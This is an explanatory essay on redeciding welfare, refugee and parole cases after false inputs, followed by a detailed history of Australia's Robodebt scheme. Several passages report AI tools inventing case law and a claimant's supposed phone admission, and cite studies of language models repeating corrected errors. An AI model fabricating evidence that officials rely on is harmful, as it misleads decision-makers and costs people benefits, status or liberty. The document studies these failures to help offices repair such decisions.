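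Justice Angus Grant found that no Federal Court ruling contained the quoted sentence. The minister's lawyer admitted at the hearing to having noticed the problem too, but attributed it to a typing error. Grant rejected that explanation. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that he would have considered the error inconsequential if the member had simply forgotten to cite a real ruling, and would not have been particularly concerned if the member had accurately paraphrased settled law without citing it. But the member had quoted a "phantom" ruling, and the quotation appeared to answer the pivotal question conclusively. Grant could not tell where the words had come from or what part they had played in the member's thinking, so he concluded that the error undermined the decision.

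Other offices can apply Grant's distinction by checking whether a real authority supports the same point as the invented one. If one does, only the citation is wrong; otherwise, the decider treated an open question as settled. Grant also counted the uncertainty about the quotation's role against the board, which makes sense because only the board could have resolved it.

Grant found faults besides the phantom quotation, including that the member had ignored Horvath's reported sentence of 180 hours of community work. After considering the faults as a whole, he set the decision aside and sent the case to a different decision-maker. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that one phantom quotation is always enough to set a decision aside.

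Nobody has established that AI produced the quotation. Horvath's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, told Mach that the question never came up in the case and that he doesn't believe an AI tool was involved. He suspects carelessness, because the government had given the board a large volume of case law and the board seems to have misunderstood it. The board directs its members not to use AI when they write decisions. The cause made no difference to Horvath, since the words were false either way, but it affects where the board would look for other errors. A careless member may have misquoted cases in other decisions, while a faulty tool could have misled every member who used it.

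### When a refugee's own evidence was false

Horvath's case involved two decisions, the 2016 grant of refugee status and the 2024 decision that took it away. Canadian law has a separate materiality test for the grant. Under section 109 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, the board may vacate refugee status if the person obtained it by misrepresenting or withholding material facts. But the board may leave the status in place if "other sufficient evidence" that it considered when it first decided the claim justifies protection.

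Suppose a woman got refugee status because the police had arrested her at a protest and because her government persecutes her religion. Years later the board learns that she invented the arrest. She can keep her status if the evidence about her religion was sufficient by itself. The board considers only the evidence it had when it first decided, so later proof of danger doesn't count. The invented quotation mattered so much in Horvath's case because the Convention excludes people who committed serious crimes, even if they have strong evidence of danger and would otherwise qualify.

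Section 109 tests whether the remaining evidence could justify the decision, regardless of what the first decider would have done. A decider who knew that the woman had lied about the arrest might have doubted everything else she said, but that doesn't count. The test therefore favours leaving the original decision alone, which helps a refugee who is trying to keep her status. It would hurt Marsh, because his savings and earlier lateness might be enough to justify a refusal even if his caseworker would have relented. If a legislature used the Canadian wording for benefit debts, it would protect the office that made the mistake.

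### A speech ban in Tasmania

Susan Neill-Fraser left prison in Tasmania on parole in 2022, after serving 13 years for the murder of her partner. She has always said she is innocent. In December 2024 the state's parole board banned her from saying so to the media. It widened the ban in 2025 to cover statements through other people and on other public platforms, according to The Point.

Susan Neill-Fraser challenged the Parole Board's media ban in court. The Queenslander's *Murderer’s ‘gag order’ lifted after AI error discovered* (2026) reports that the board had relied on a "rationale document" by its secretary. The court heard that the cases cited to support the ban did not exist, and that the document's examples of similar conditions elsewhere were "AI hallucinations". Pulse Tasmania's *Parole Board lifts media gag order on Susan Neill-Fraser, law centre says* reports that the board withdrew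 the ban in August 2026, about 20 months after it began. Justice Stephen Estcourt formally lifted it on 15 September, and the board didn't object.

Estcourt gave three grounds: the board had denied her procedural fairness, the ban was legally unreasonable, and its terms were uncertain. Real precedents would not have made the procedure fair or the wording clear, so she could probably have won even if every case in the document had been genuine. Nobody had to work out whether the board would have imposed the ban without the invented cases. Under the Australian test, she would have had a good argument that the board might not have done so, because a member hesitating over such an unusual restriction could easily have been reassured by the claim that other boards had imposed it.

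The Tasmanian government has since commissioned the consultancy KordaMentha to review the parole board. *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance* (Carolino, 2026) lists the review's tasks, which include examining any other instances of unreliable AI-generated material in matters before the board. That should help identify other parolees who may have been affected. The review can lead to changes in the law, procedures and training, but the listed tasks don't include retesting those parolees' conditions.

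### Orders that judges withdrew

Judges who find false material in their own orders sometimes start again without first testing whether it affected the outcome. In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out errors. In New Jersey, Julien Neals had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix, and his opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate had paused a state law against diversity programmes in public education, and his order misquoted the law. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October, Neals attributed the errors to an intern's use of ChatGPT, and Wingate attributed his to a law clerk's use of another AI tool, Perplexity.

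Wingate's replacement order kept the pause in place, so the errors made no difference to the immediate result. Withdrawing the first version was still sensible, because people have to follow a court order and can't rely on one that misquotes the law. It also took little work, since each judge had one order to rewrite and all the parties were already in court. An office with thousands of doubtful decisions would need to do far more work to apply the automatic form of the test.

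### Where removing the input doesn't work

The materiality test assumes that someone can take the false input away and see what remains. In medicine this often works. Xu and colleagues could take retracted trials out of pooled results, in their 2025 study in the BMJ, because such a result is a weighted average:

pooled effect = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ

Here *xᵢ* is the effect measured in trial *i* and *wᵢ* is that trial's weight. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 9, 3 and 0 points in three equally weighted trials. The average is 4. If the first trial turns out to be fraudulent, removing it lowers the average to 1.5.

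Even with a formula, someone has to decide how large a change must be to count. The drug still appears to lower blood pressure, but many doctors would no longer prescribe it. In the BMJ study, nearly twice as many results gained or lost statistical significance as changed direction, so the share of results counted as changed depends heavily on the definition. English judges face the same difficulty when they apply the words "substantially different".

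Marsh's caseworker used no formula and left no record of how much weight the phone call got, and may not know. The reasons may also have affected each other. Marsh's earlier lateness looks like dishonesty next to an admission that he knew about the overpayment, but more like forgetfulness without it. If a reviewer crosses out the phone call but keeps the caseworker's view of the lateness, the false input still affects the decision. McDonald-Norman cites an Australian judge, Justice Lee, who doubted that anyone could put the parts of a witness's testimony into "hermetically sealed boxes". McDonald-Norman also recalls a judge asking whether a wall of ten bricks falls down when someone removes one or two, and answers that it depends on how the wall was built.

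A false input can also keep true ones out of the file. The caseworker thought Marsh had already confessed, and so had no reason to ring him and ask why he was late. He might have explained that he was in hospital that month. Deleting the invented call doesn't add this explanation, so a reviewer who reads only the remaining papers won't learn of it.

The exclusion test therefore suits calculations, and decisions where the record shows that a separate reason was enough. For a judgement like the one about Marsh, following the Australian court is better than trying to reconstruct the caseworker's thinking. If the false input was relevant to something the caseworker weighed, and the result could realistically have been different, the office should hear from Marsh and then decide again. Because the office holds the access log and the decision record, it should also have to show that an input was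 harmless, rather than Marsh having to show that it wasn't.

The test gets Marsh only a new decision on whether the council should write off his £2,400, and he may still lose. The High Court sent LPDT back to the tribunal, and Ms Hippolyte's successful appeal did not give her permanent residence.

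## Deciding again without the influence of the bad input

The council must now decide again whether to write off Owen Marsh's £2,400. The easiest way is to return the file to the caseworker who refused him, with a note to ignore the phone call because it never took place. The caseworker may sincerely try to ignore the call and still think of Marsh as a man who knowingly kept money that wasn't his.

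### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, found that a belief can survive after people learn that its basis was false. In two experiments with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers gave them false scores, which Changing Minds' *Belief Perseverance* lists as 10, 17 or 24 out of 25, then told them the scores had been assigned at random. Participants accepted this, but the false scores still affected how they rated their own ability. Observers who watched the whole exchange also kept their first impressions.

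The participants' mistaken beliefs about themselves generally disappeared when the researchers also explained how such beliefs persist. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) likewise report that just telling people the truth after an experiment often doesn't fully undo the deception, and that explaining the process works better. Marsh's caseworker is judging someone else, though, so the same explanation might not work as well.

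False information about events can also keep influencing people after it is corrected. In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read about a warehouse fire, apparently caused by volatile materials that someone had carelessly stored in a closet. The readers later learned that the closet had been empty. They remembered the correction, but some still said that the volatile materials had made the fire intense, or that an insurer might refuse to pay because of negligence. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert's *Memory and Discredited Information* describes an earlier explanation, that people draw conclusions from false information before they see the correction and then can't find and change them all.

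Another explanation is that a correction leaves events unexplained. According to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, people may keep using a false cause if nobody gives them a true one. In six experiments with 1,446 participants, *To be continued* found that people often relied on information even when they recognised it as misleading, partly because it offered an explanation. The invented phone call explains why Marsh reported his pay rise late. If he was late because he was in hospital, the caseworker needs to know that before deciding again.

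False information may have only a small average effect after it is corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining correlation of 0.05. If that correlation applied to refusals, it would be roughly the difference between 475 and 525 refusals in 1,000 cases. Corrections worked less well when the false claim had come from a credible source or people had heard it several times, and a claim in an official file could easily meet both conditions.

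For impressions of a person, the evidence is weaker still. *Did he or didn't he?* tested retracted accusations in three experiments and found a small continuing effect in one and none in the other two. Researchers also disagree about whether correcting false scientific claims works. A meta-analysis of 75 studies by Chan and Albarracín did not rule out an average effect of zero (d = 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.26). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute that result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracín (2025) have replied.

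### Jurors and officials

Courts often tell jurors to disregard something they have already heard. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies of mock jurors, with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not reliably remove the effect. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* notes that appeal courts still accept the instruction as a sufficient safeguard.

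In *Inadmissible testimony, instructions to disregard, and the jury* (Kassin and Sommers, 1997), jurors followed an instruction to disregard evidence when it wasn't credible but not when the judge excluded it on a legal technicality, according to a blog post, *Effective?* (2019). The council should therefore tell the caseworker that a language model made up the phone call, as well as asking them to ignore it. An instruction may work less well for travel records that are accurate but that an office can no longer treat as proof of where a family lives.

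It is unclear how far these results apply to officials. Officials are trained and usually have to give reasons, which may help them disregard a false input. They also have heavy caseloads and, if they made the first decision, a reason to defend it. Professional experience doesn't seem to make people immune to irrelevant facts. *Judge AI* (2026) describes experiments in which federal judges were more likely than law students to let a defendant's sympathetic character influence them, although it was legally irrelevant. Being influenced by an irrelevant fact is different, however, from relying on a fact they knew to be false.

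The laboratory studies suggest a simple precaution, which is to give the file to a caseworker who never saw the false claim. Researchers usually compare people who read a false claim and its correction with a control group that never saw the claim, as *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* explains. The council wants Marsh's new decision to be the one that someone in the control group would make, and using a new caseworker is a more reliable way to get it than asking the first one to disregard the claim.

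### Language models and withdrawn facts

If the new caseworker uses a language model, the office can't rely on it to identify sources that are no longer valid. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers that journals had retracted. The models labelled 82% to 88% of them as not retracted, although the retractions came at least nine months before the models' training data ended. These models ran offline, and one with web access could have looked the papers up. Asking a model to look for errors didn't solve the problem, because one of the three reported "clear errors" in at least 97% of the articles from each of eight journals, and almost none of them had been retracted.

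Telling a model that a fact has been withdrawn can lead it to change an answer that should stay the same. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten models to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B should still win after losing priority. The models all chose correctly at first. After the researchers withdrew the priority, the models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. Letting them reason briefly raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Across four kinds of task, instructions to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stay the same.

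A model told to disregard Marsh's phone call might therefore recommend a write-off without properly considering his savings. That would favour Marsh, but the same mistake could deprive someone else of a benefit that other evidence still supports.

A summary written before the correction can also carry the error forward. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that store their conclusions for later use. When the researchers corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, the agent's later answers were 90.7% accurate. Removing the conclusion raised accuracy to 99.6%.

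*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) shows why the original evidence needs to stay in the file. In one problem, someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. A false note lists the total cost of the pens as $27, so the model answers $55 instead of $46. Kwon then started a new session with only a short summary of the first and told the model that the cost of the pens was wrong. On problems like this, two models recovered the right total at least 99% of the time if the summary kept the prices and quantities, and never if it kept only the wrong total. One of them, Grok 4.3, gave a wrong answer 57% of the time with a summary that kept only the wrong total, but always declined to answer when the summary was blank.

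Some stronger models also declined to answer when the bad summary was included, until Kwon required them to enter a number. Claude Opus 4.8 then repeated the old wrong total 85% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 72% of the time. A form on which a model enters an overpayment should therefore allow "not enough information" as an answer. Newer models may do better on all these tests, and an office can check by running some of the tests on the model it uses.

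### A procedure for the second decision

For a decision that involves judgement, like Marsh's, the council could proceed as follows:

1. Someone other than the decider rebuilds the file from the original documents. This person removes the false input and everything derived from it, adds any corrected facts, and locks the old file away.
2. The council tells Marsh what it removed and why, and asks whether he has anything to add.
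3. A caseworker who has never seen the case decides it without seeing the first outcome.
4. If the caseworker uses a model, it starts a new session with no stored memory and sees only the rebuilt file.
5. The caseworker writes down the decision and the reasons before anyone compares them with the first decision.

The first step is to remove the model's whole summary, any emails that repeat the admission, and the first caseworker's comments about Marsh's honesty, not just the sentence about the phone call. Changing "he admitted" to "he allegedly admitted" isn't enough. In *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026), models wrote articles from a mixture of true and false accounts, and some were also given earlier articles as sources. By the last round, the articles from models given earlier ones included complete false claims 7.29 percentage points more often than the other models' articles,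 but endorsed them 8.33 points less often. Removing the false details from the earlier articles made little difference overall, because the false accounts were still among the other sources.

True evidence can limit the harm from a false record that staff miss. In *MemDoctor* (2026), distorted records raised an AI agent's failure rate by 68 percentage points when it had no other evidence, but by only 10 when it did. So the person rebuilding the file should restore useful documents as carefully as they remove bad ones. They should also leave out reassuring notes such as "no correction on record". *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found that models caught fewer outdated documents when a true note said that no replacement was recorded.

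Hiding the first outcome matters for models as well as people. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes after showing them a low score presented as an earlier evaluation. The earlier score was random, but it lowered the scores seven of the models gave. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by about 0.7 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. The researchers tested a warning to disregard the earlier score in one setting, and it did not reduce the effect there.

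Models also tend to repeat their earlier answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked a small Google model which of two latitudes was right for a city, then let it answer again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was shown and 32.5% when that answer was hidden. The tested models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answers, so telling a model that its first answer was wrong is a poor way to get an independent second one.

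A caseworker who knows that this is a second decision can guess that the first was a refusal. The council can make that harder by putting Marsh's file in the ordinary queue of requests to write off debts.

The caseworker should write the reasons before seeing the earlier result, because someone who knows that result may look for reasons to agree with it. Comparing the two decisions afterward is still useful because it might show, for example, that the new caseworker overlooked Marsh's savings. The caseworker can then reconsider, but both versions should stay on file.

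### Cost, context and the right to know

If rebuilding each file adds half an hour, the work per debt written off rises from ten hours to 15 across the 1,000 files like Marsh's, which is still reasonable. The office can recalculate Joan Pell's debt from her correct pay, so her case needs none of this work.

Good records of the facts behind each conclusion would reduce the work of deciding again. In Chae and colleagues' test, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair. When a model recorded only the facts that materially supported each conclusion, its records covered about half of the dependent conclusions in the longest chains, but 95% to 100% of those that needed repair. Using such records cut the number of conclusions the agents had to rework by 44% to 57%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

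A clean file may also lack something the decider needs. *StateWise* (2026) found that deleting a false record from an AI agent's memory reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed for the task. The first caseworker may know, for example, that Marsh has trouble reading official letters. The person rebuilding the file can ask what the caseworker saw or heard directly, and pass that on without the caseworker's opinion of Marsh.

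Marsh should get a list of the removed items and the reason for removing each one. He may object, because a discarded summary could include a true detail that helps him. But if he writes back "I never made that phone call", the new caseworker will learn about the call. The person rebuilding the file can offer to keep such comments separate. If Marsh wants the caseworker to read them, his right to be heard should come first, and the council should then explain how the model invented the call and how false impressions can linger.

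### Who has to prove what

Records get lost over time, so the result of a new decision may depend on who has to prove the facts. Suppose Pell's payroll error was discovered after six years, when her employer had closed and nobody could find her payslips. If the office asked her to prove that she had earned £870 a month, she might lose again for lack of evidence.

The office is claiming the £1,940 debt, so it should have to justify the claim with evidence it still trusts. If it has none, it should cancel the debt and refund what she has paid. American credit bureaus follow a similar rule when they delete a disputed debt that nobody can verify.

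The £485 a month that Pell lost is harder to decide, because claimants normally have to show that they qualify. But the office had accepted her claim and was paying her until the false figures arrived. Removing those figures should put her back in that position, and the office should have to show why she didn't qualify. She would still need to tell the office about later changes, such as a pay rise or a move, because it stopped collecting information about her when it stopped paying.

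Someone whose first claim failed because of a false input has no earlier acceptance to return to. Suppose an office refused 1,000 such people, 700 of whom were entitled, and only 40% of those 700 can still find their papers. If the office insists on papers, it pays 280 people and wrongly refuses 420. If it pays everyone, it wrongly pays 300. More generally, let *p* be the share who were entitled and *k* the share of those people who can still prove it. Paying everyone causes fewer errors if

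1 − p < p(1 − k), or p > 1 / (2 − k)

With *k* at 40%, the threshold is 62.5% if a wrongful payment and a wrongful refusal are equally bad and nobody who was ineligible can produce convincing papers. The threshold should be lower if a refusal would leave a family without food. The office can estimate *p* by thoroughly investigating a random sample, using tax and bank records as well as the claimants' own papers.

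The office could ask each person for a signed account and check it against the records it still has. It should not hold missing papers against someone if the office destroyed them or took years to admit its mistake. A person who knowingly supplied the false input has a much weaker case for this help, and it is fair to ask them to prove their entitlement again.

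## How Australia withdrew the Robodebt debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian federal government's Robodebt scheme used a faulty calculation based on tax records to claim back benefits from people who had supposedly earned too much. These people had to prove the claims wrong, but often no longer had the papers to do so. The government later had to find and withdraw hundreds of thousands of debts, although its files didn't mark which ones came from the faulty calculation.

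### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office assesses income by the year. Robodebt's software estimated fortnightly earnings from tax office figures by *income averaging*, which spreads a total evenly over the fortnights it covers.

Suppose Leah Novak, an invented example, works in a cannery from July to December and earns $26,000, or $2,000 a fortnight. The work then dries up. From January to June she receives an unemployment benefit of $550 a fortnight and truthfully reports that she earns nothing. The cannery keeps her on its books as a casual, so its return to the tax office shows $26,000 for the full year. The software divides this by 26 fortnights:

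| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Real pay per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged pay per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit per fortnight | None claimed | $550 |

Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. Novak would have been entitled to only $100 a fortnight if she had earned $1,000. The software therefore calculates that she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes $5,850, although she actually owes nothing.

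The $26,000 is accurate, but many patterns of pay add up to it, so it can't prove what she earned in a particular fortnight. Averaging gives the right answer for someone on a steady wage, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work.

### How silence became proof

The debt depended on the person's reply as well as the tax figure, as Murphy (2021) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, his judgment on a class action against the scheme. The system notified the person that the tax office's information differed from what they had reported, and gave them a deadline to confirm or update their income. If they sent nothing, or too little to explain the difference, the software treated their reports as false and their earnings as equal each fortnight. It then sent them a debt notice. The government could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

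Novak might fail to answer because the letter went to an old address, or because the cannery had closed and she couldn't get her payslips. Neither reason makes it more likely that she earned $1,000 a fortnight. The government already had evidence about those fortnights in her own reports, and the annual total didn't contradict them.

Before 2015, staff investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest files a year. They could demand records from employers and used averaging only as a last resort (Manthorpe, 2021, *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program*, a Commonwealth Ombudsman report). Under Robodebt, staff rarely asked employers for records, and the scheme produced about 20,000 debts a week (Carney, 2026, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

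Answering the letter also carried a risk. If Novak correctly confirmed that she had earned $26,000, officials could record that she had agreed to the averaged figures. Manthorpe doubted that people who confirmed their earnings understood that the software would spread their pay over the year. The online system also warned them that they might have to repay more than necessary if they gave no information.

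The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the June 2026 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The average claim was about $4,070, and the average recovery was about $1,970. Carney, drawing on the later public inquiry, gives higher counts of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people.

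### Why tribunal rulings didn't stop the scheme

By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The government neither applied those rulings to everyone's debts nor asked a court to decide whether the tribunal was right, and it kept the scheme going for another two and a half years. Carney says the government did not challenge its losses at the tribunal's first level because it wanted to keep them from becoming public.

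Very few of the debts reached the tribunal. Carney calculates that one in 2,000 did. By the benefits agency's own count, about 2,000 averaged debts out of 525,648 did, or about one in 260. Either way, the government could lose a case, accept the result for one person, and go on collecting from hundreds who had never appealed.

In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services had also warned that averaging might not fit the law, which required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way payments were calculated would not change. More appeals might not have ended the scheme sooner, because the people running it already had reason to think it was unlawful.

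Australia has since replaced the tribunal. The new tribunal's leaders can refer a problem that affects many cases to the responsible department, which has three months to report what it has done. Carney considers this a real improvement, but points out that nothing guarantees the department will fix the problem.

### What the *Amato* orders settled

A test case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, ended the legal argument. On 27 November 2019 the government agreed to court orders declaring Ms Amato's debt invalid, because the averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that she owed it. This went further than finding the amount wrong, since even if she had earned exactly the average every fortnight, the officials would have had no evidence of it.

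The orders covered only Amato's debt. In February 2020, in its defence to the class action, the government accepted that averaging gave it no legal basis for claiming a debt, but denied that it had to refund the money. It argued that some of the people suing had really been overpaid. In May it announced that it would refund everyone who had repaid a debt based on averaging, but it continued to deny in court that the law required this.

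In June 2021, the court made a general declaration that a debt was invalid if officials had relied only on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person probably earned a constant amount or anything else to support that assumption. So officials can still treat a person's wage as steady if they have some reason to believe it was.

### Finding the averaged debts

On 19 November 2019, eight days before the *Amato* orders, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged data alone and would look for those it had already raised. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, had no marker on its files to show which method had been used to calculate a debt, so staff had to examine the debts one by one.

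They did have a useful clue, which is that averaging leaves the same figure in fortnight after fortnight. Novak's file would show $1,000 thirteen times in a row. The agency started with debts where at least 90% of the fortnights had consecutive identical earnings, then took those with some repetition, and then those with none. Because a steady wage leaves the same pattern, staff also had to compare the figures with the tax statements and read any notes on the file. They sorted the scheme's debts into four groups:

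| Basis of the debt | Recovery after sorting | Refund from July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging alone | Frozen | Yes |
| Partly averaging | Frozen | Yes |
| Other evidence, such as payslips | Continued | No |
| Averaging to which the person had "agreed" | Continued | Yes |

The clue helped only with debts the agency knew to look at. In February 2020 the agency added debts from the scheme's first year, before the online system opened, and others that its computers had failed to list. These additions included more than 97,000 averaged debts, nearly a fifth of the eventual total. In May the government announced that it would refund 470,000 debts. By August the count was 525,648, about 70% of all debts raised under the scheme.

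Some files didn't contain enough information to show how the debt was calculated. Staff could pass these to a helpdesk, but the agency didn't explain to the Ombudsman how the helpdesk reached an answer. Staff also recorded which group they had chosen, but not why. Manthorpe criticised this because it gave the people affected little basis for challenging the choice.

The agency checked 45,000 of the sorting decisions. In June 2020 it estimated that it might still have missed 2,000 to 6,000 averaged debts, but by October it had found only 113. The estimate may have been too high, and the agency never explained how it reached it. But it is equally possible that most of the missed debts were still on the books, because the people who owed them had received no letter about a refund. The accounting firm KPMG judged the process reasonable given the state of the records, but noted that the agency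 had accepted a high risk of missing some debts.

### An incomplete freeze

The agency froze each debt only after staff had identified it as averaged, and kept collecting the rest even though it knew that a large share of the debts had no legal basis. Manthorpe would have paused every debt under the scheme and resumed collecting the valid ones as staff cleared them. He reasoned that a short delay in collecting a real debt does far less harm than collecting a false one.

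The agency replied that its computers couldn't freeze averaged debts automatically. When someone with several debts made a repayment, the system divided the money among them in a fixed order, so staff had to freeze the averaged debts by hand, one person at a time. The agency also worried that stopping and restarting collection would confuse people. The Ombudsman didn't share that worry, because the agency had already paused debts for natural disasters and the COVID-19 pandemic.

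Some repayments continued after the debts were frozen. One person had both an ordinary debt and a frozen one. When deductions from their benefit had paid off the ordinary debt, the system automatically put the remainder towards the frozen one. In September 2020, the agency identified 5,833 people who were still paying averaged debts through direct debit and similar arrangements, which only they could cancel. It had not made sure that they all knew they could stop.

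A frozen debt also still counted as a debt, so the person it was raised against couldn't get an advance on future benefits. One person was offered a job but had no money for petrol to get there, and the agency refused them an advance several times because of a debt that later proved to be based on averaged income. A proper freeze would have suspended these side effects as well as the repayments.

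For six months after the November announcement, people had little more than a short website notice about what the agency was doing. The agency had reasons for caution, including the class action, but it could have answered the most obvious question by sending people a letter saying that it was checking their debt and that they did not need to do anything yet.

### Refunds, and who didn't get them

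The agency cancelled the debts under social security law, which allowed the head of the department to review a debt and decide instead that the person owed nothing. People didn't have to appeal first. The government could presumably have used the same power in 2017, when the tribunal was telling it that averaging proved nothing.

A refund covered the whole debt, with any interest and fees, even if only part of it was calculated by averaging. Someone whose debt was calculated from payslips for twelve fortnights and by averaging for one got everything back. This was generous, and it spared staff from recalculating hundreds of thousands of debts from old pay records.

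People still on benefits received their refunds automatically from July 2020, because the agency had their bank details. Former recipients had to confirm their bank details online, with no deadline. The system couldn't pay more than $6,999 into an account in one day, so the agency sent larger refunds in instalments. By 3 September it had dealt with the debts of about 356,570 people and refunded $620.4 million. Manthorpe judged this part of the work efficient overall.

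His main concern was for people who would get no refund. The agency wrote to those due one but had no plan to write to the others, and it had told people not to contact it. If staff had misclassified someone's debt, that person might therefore keep waiting to hear about a refund. The agency accepted his recommendation to write to everyone it had decided not to refund and explain how they could ask for a review.

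Before the government changed its position, the tribunal had upheld, at least in part, averaged debts belonging to about 1,400 people who had appealed. Under staff guidance from August 2020, these people would get no refund because the agency couldn't change a tribunal's decision. A person who had challenged a false debt could therefore end up worse off than someone who had paid the same kind of debt without complaint. The guidance soon changed to say that a specialist team would look at each case. In February 2021, the agency told the Ombudsman that it was still taking legal advice on whether it could pay them.

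The automatic refund also excluded debts raised before 1 July 2015, although officials had used averaging since at least the 1990s, and probably longer. In small samples of the agency's earlier checks, 17% of those from 2009 and 24% of those from 2011 had led to averaged debts, though the agency didn't explain how it chose the samples. For these older debts, the agency agreed to check for averaging if the person asked, and to cancel the part of the debt that had no other support. Someone with a debt from 2014 therefore has to know about the problem, and may get back less than someone with an identical debt from 2016.

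### Could the debts come back?

Cancelling an averaged debt didn't prevent the agency from raising a new one for the same months based on payslips or other evidence. In early 2021 the agency was still considering when to do so. Two of Manthorpe's nine recommendations were that it either explain this possibility to people or publicly rule it out. The agency accepted the other seven but only "noted" these two. Under the 2021 settlement, the government promised not to revive the invalid debts, but that promise didn't cover debts supported by proper evidence.

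A new debt would be only as accurate as the new evidence. Bank statements, for example, show when someone received their pay but not when they earned it, and may include refunds of work expenses. They also show pay after tax, while benefits depend on pay before tax. The agency converted one to the other with a calculator that treated anyone with a yearly income above $18,200 as having paid tax evenly over the period. This was a smaller version of the mistake that had caused Robodebt. The agency told the Ombudsman that it wouldn't raise future debts from bank statements alone.

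About 240,000 checks were unfinished when the policy changed in November 2019. Many of the people being checked had already received letters warning that the agency might average their income if they didn't reply. Some may have sent information or agreed to a figure because of that threat. The agency promised to write to the people being checked before continuing the checks, and accepted that its new letters should correct the old ones.

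When the agency could find no other evidence, it sometimes left a person's request for review on hold. This kept the person from going to the tribunal, which could hear a case only after the internal review had ended. Manthorpe told the agency to decide on the evidence it already had, without the averaged figures. For someone like Novak, that would mean believing the reports she had made at the time.

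### The settlement that was itself reopened

The class action began in November 2019, and the two sides settled a year later, on the first day of the trial. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. The government would pay $112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds. By the time of the settlement, it had refunded $707.9 million of the $751 million, so the main remaining claim was for interest on the money it had wrongly held.

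The judge thought this was a very good result for the people suing, partly because he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. He thought a "stuff-up" was more likely than a conspiracy. That was reasonable given the documents he had, but the government held many more.

A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. It made public thousands of documents, many of which the government had not handed over in the class action. They supported a new claim, misfeasance in public office. This requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that they also knew of or recklessly ignored the harm they would cause.

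In September 2024, more than three years after the approval, two members of the class asked for extra time to appeal against it. They argued that no judge who had seen the documents would have found $112 million reasonable. An appeal court was due to hear them in August 2025, but the two sides reached a new agreement in July.

On 23 June 2026, Beach set aside the orders approving the first settlement. He could do so without deciding whether the new evidence would have won the appeal, because both sides consented and nobody else stood to lose. The government had agreed not to ask for the $112 million back. Because both sides consented, the case offers limited help to anyone who wants to reopen a settlement when the other side objects. Beach left in place the 2021 declaration on when averaged debts were invalid. He said that the evidence of misfeasance was stronger from 2017 onwards, when the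 scheme's problems had become well known.

### Who gets the new money

The new settlement provides up to $475 million in compensation, plus $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for running the payments. Most people can choose between a fixed sum and an individual assessment. The fixed sums depend on what happened to the debt:

| What happened | Fixed payment | Proof of loss |
|---|---|---|
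| The government collected money on a wholly averaged debt, or more than the person owed after a proper recalculation | $1,750 | Not needed |
| It collected nothing on an averaged debt, or no more than the person owed after recalculation | $1,000 | Needed |
| It calculated the debt only from information the person sent after a Robodebt letter | None | Not applicable |

People can receive more through an individual assessment, including up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, but they must support the claim with evidence. The settlement also covers some people who became ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. These people had no claim under the first settlement.

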